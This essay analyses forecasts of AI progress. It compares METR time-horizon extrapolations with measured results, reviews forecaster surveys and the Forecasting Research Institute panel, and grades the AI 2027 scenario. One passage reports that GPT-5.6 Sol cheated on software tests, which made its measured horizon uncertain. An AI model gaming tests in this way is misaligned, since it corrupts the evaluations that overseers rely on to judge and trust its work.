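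The share of firms using AI can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%. In the United States it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Those two figures fit both linear growth, which would bring the share to 26% after another eight months, and exponential growth, which would bring it to 27%. The measure also counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has automated a department. It can lag behind capability for years because a new benchmark record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control, as Faster, Please! argues in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

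Productivity studies come closest to measuring useful output. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) discusses a randomised study in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI, even though benchmark scores were rising rapidly. Current models are much stronger, so the result may be out of date.

A newer study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no increase in downloads. MIT Sloan describes it in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). These figures are estimates of a difference, not repeated measurements over time, so they can't show whether growth is linear or exponential.

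Output may grow more slowly than ability because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose coding takes up 36% of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Releases then come 1.3 times as fast, which would match the study. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would come only about 1.6 times as fast, because somebody would still have to decide what to build, review it and fix what users report. AI models' coding ability could therefore keep growing exponentially while the number of releases levelled off.

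## How earlier extrapolations turned out

A dated forecast is a stricter test of a trend than a curve fitted to past data, because an analyst can keep adjusting the curve until it matches. Several groups published dated forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and early 2026, and enough AI models have come out since to check some of the forecasts.

### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. The newest model in that analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out in February. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives it a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, so t months later the best model should have had a horizon of

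h = 60·2^(t/7) minutes

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 11.4 months later, or 1.63 doubling times, so the forecast is 185 minutes (3.1 hours). The table shows the same calculation for three other models. The first three measured values come from METR's data file, as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| AI model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast | Measured (95% interval) | Measured divided by forecast |
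|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 h | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4) | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5 | 2.6 h | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6) | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 h | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6) | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.4 | 3.8 h | at least 16 h | at least 4.2 |

METR's fitted line gives a forecast similar to the one based on a single model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extends the line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. Counting back from that date at the paper's doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about two and a half hours for February 2026.

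The 95% interval for that doubling time was 166 to 240 days, which would put the forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 between 2.7 and 4.2 hours. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was also wide, at 32 to 106 minutes. Combining the extremes of both intervals gives a forecast of 1.5 to 7.5 hours, which overlaps with the interval measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

That overlap makes the forecast look better than it was, because comparisons between AI models are more precise than estimates of a single model's horizon. The new tasks didn't cause the miss, since on the original tasks the horizon grew from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, again about twice the forecast.

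The forecast missed by less at an 80% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of about 15 minutes leads to a forecast of 46 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measured 70 minutes. Some of the large gap at 50% may therefore come from the shortage of reliable long tasks.

A linear extrapolation of METR's time horizon was far less accurate than the exponential one. The horizon rose by about 2.4 minutes a month from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that pace, it would have been under an hour and a half in February 2026, about an eighth of what METR measured.

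METR had also warned that the pace might have picked up. Its paper gives a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, which implies time horizons of 3.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 figure is close to the measured value, but the Opus 4.6 figure is less than half the measured value. Growth may therefore have been exponential, as extrapolated, but at a faster rate.

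### A forecast that failed within months

*Think Fast* (2026) applied the time-horizon method to questions that models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. An exponential curve fit the results better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and the horizon doubled only about once a year. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

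*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on tests run in September and puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so the size of the jump is uncertain, though it was clearly upward. An exponential had fitted seven years of data well, but it badly underestimated the horizon of a model released a few months later.

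### What forecasters expected

Forecasters can allow for things that a fitted curve leaves out. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
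| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Some participants therefore had a much easier task than the table suggests.

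SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the table on which the median forecast was too high. Some participants had expected scores to climb through the steep part of an S-curve and level off near 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI later found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, which makes that explanation more plausible.

Many participants assumed exponential revenue growth of two to three times a year. Growth from the end of 2024 was about 4.8 times, so they were again wrong about the rate rather than the general shape.

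Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. A month later, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has a horizon of about a working week, so it reached the top of her first range with almost four months of the year left. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would be about 80 hours at the end of December, closer to her second guess than to her first. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so this is only a rough comparison.

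### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of accurate predictions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

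On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount experts expected over more than eight months. Naam's figure of about 4 hours would already exceed all three medians.

The median expert forecast was a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over the 8.4 months left in the year. That is 1.18 doublings, or one every seven months, which almost exactly matches METR's old trend. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours.

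The panel's longer forecast predicted even slower growth. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean that each doubling took around three years. Some panellists may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a horizon, but otherwise the forecast implies a sharp slowdown.

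The question about 2026 can't resolve before the year ends. In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* gives the two values as 11 and 270 hours at a 50% success rate. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is also at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of about four hours. On that estimate, the medians look too low, but not by much.

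### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI models take over coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027. The scenario includes checkable numerical predictions, which the group compared with events in early 2026. It gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) combines these scores by category and reports that events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

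At that pace, an event the scenario places 21 months after publication would happen after 32 months. The transition from automated coding to superintelligence would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of spanning 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved the transition even later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends a lot on how the forecasters averaged the predictions. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The forecasters preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the grade. That is a sensible reason, but averaging by category has its own problems. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, judged reality to be only about a month behind the scenario. A one-month lag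 after six months is a pace of roughly 83%, so the two assessments are closer than they seem.

Individual scores were also hard to settle:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.
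- AI's speed-up of software research scored only 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, before the scenario began.

The forecasters also graded their own work, and nobody measures research speed-ups well enough to check that part of it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, used 75% for his own forecast. The group had changed its grading in the meantime, so the rise doesn't show that progress had come ten points closer to the predictions. It had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst misses. It had also begun to estimate the speed-ups from public and internal models separately.

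A single figure for the pace of progress is a poor test of a curve's shape, because an accelerating scenario looks much like a steady trend at first. The trajectory that matched METR's 80% horizon in early 2026 reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. To get there from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra, the best model measured as of September, has a 50% horizon of about one working week. Its 80% horizon must be shorter than that, and so less than a third of the year-end forecast, which is almost certainly too high.

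### Later dates and better models

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, while time horizons were growing faster than METR's long-run trend. A forecast can move later even when progress is faster than the long-run trend, if the forecaster expected even faster progress.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI model can automate coding after its time horizon doubles eight more times, and expects each doubling to take three months, for a total of 24 months. A year later, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. Models can now do tasks eight times as long, but at that pace the remaining five doublings should take another 20 months, which moves the forecast from month 24 to month 32.

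A forecaster may also decide that automation requires a longer horizon than they first thought, for example after learning that models pass coding tests but produce code that maintainers reject. Three extra doublings at four months each would delay the forecast date by a year, even if measured progress had matched expectations exactly.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tasks and results for newer models.

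Forecasts also differ partly because they use different definitions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. To qualify, an AI model must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Progress on longer software tasks is only weak evidence about when a model will meet that standard.

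### How long it takes to tell the curves apart

So far, the outcomes count most clearly against linear growth in minutes and against a fixed seven-month doubling time. They also count against the early plateau that Ge and colleagues estimated and against AI 2027's very steep curve. They are consistent with an exponential that doubles every three to five months and with a mildly superexponential curve.

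Two forecast curves can be told apart only once the gap between them exceeds the measurement error. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends about a factor of two in each direction. A twofold gap might be detectable with several models together, but with a single model it would have to be closer to fourfold. The next table shows how long the curves take to move that far apart if they start at the same horizon and, except in the second row, initially double every four months.

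| Curves | Twofold difference | Fourfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and exponential | 10 months | 16 months |
| Exponentials that double every 4 and every 7 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| Exponential and superexponential, each doubling 15% shorter | 14 months | 17 months |
| Exponential and superexponential, each doubling 8% shorter | 19 months | 25 months |

We can learn little from shorter periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was obviously better.

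These waiting times also hold only if METR can keep measuring. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it will be about 440 hours after 19 months, while the milder superexponential curve will have reached twice that. To see the difference, METR would need tasks that take people 11 working weeks or more, but only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 took at least 16 hours.

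A first rough check using GPT-6 Astra shows no sign that the horizon is doubling faster. It doubled every 3.2 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, and then every 4 months up to Astra, assuming a 40-hour working week. But if the ratio between the last two horizons were too high or too low by a factor of two, the recent doubling time could be anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months.
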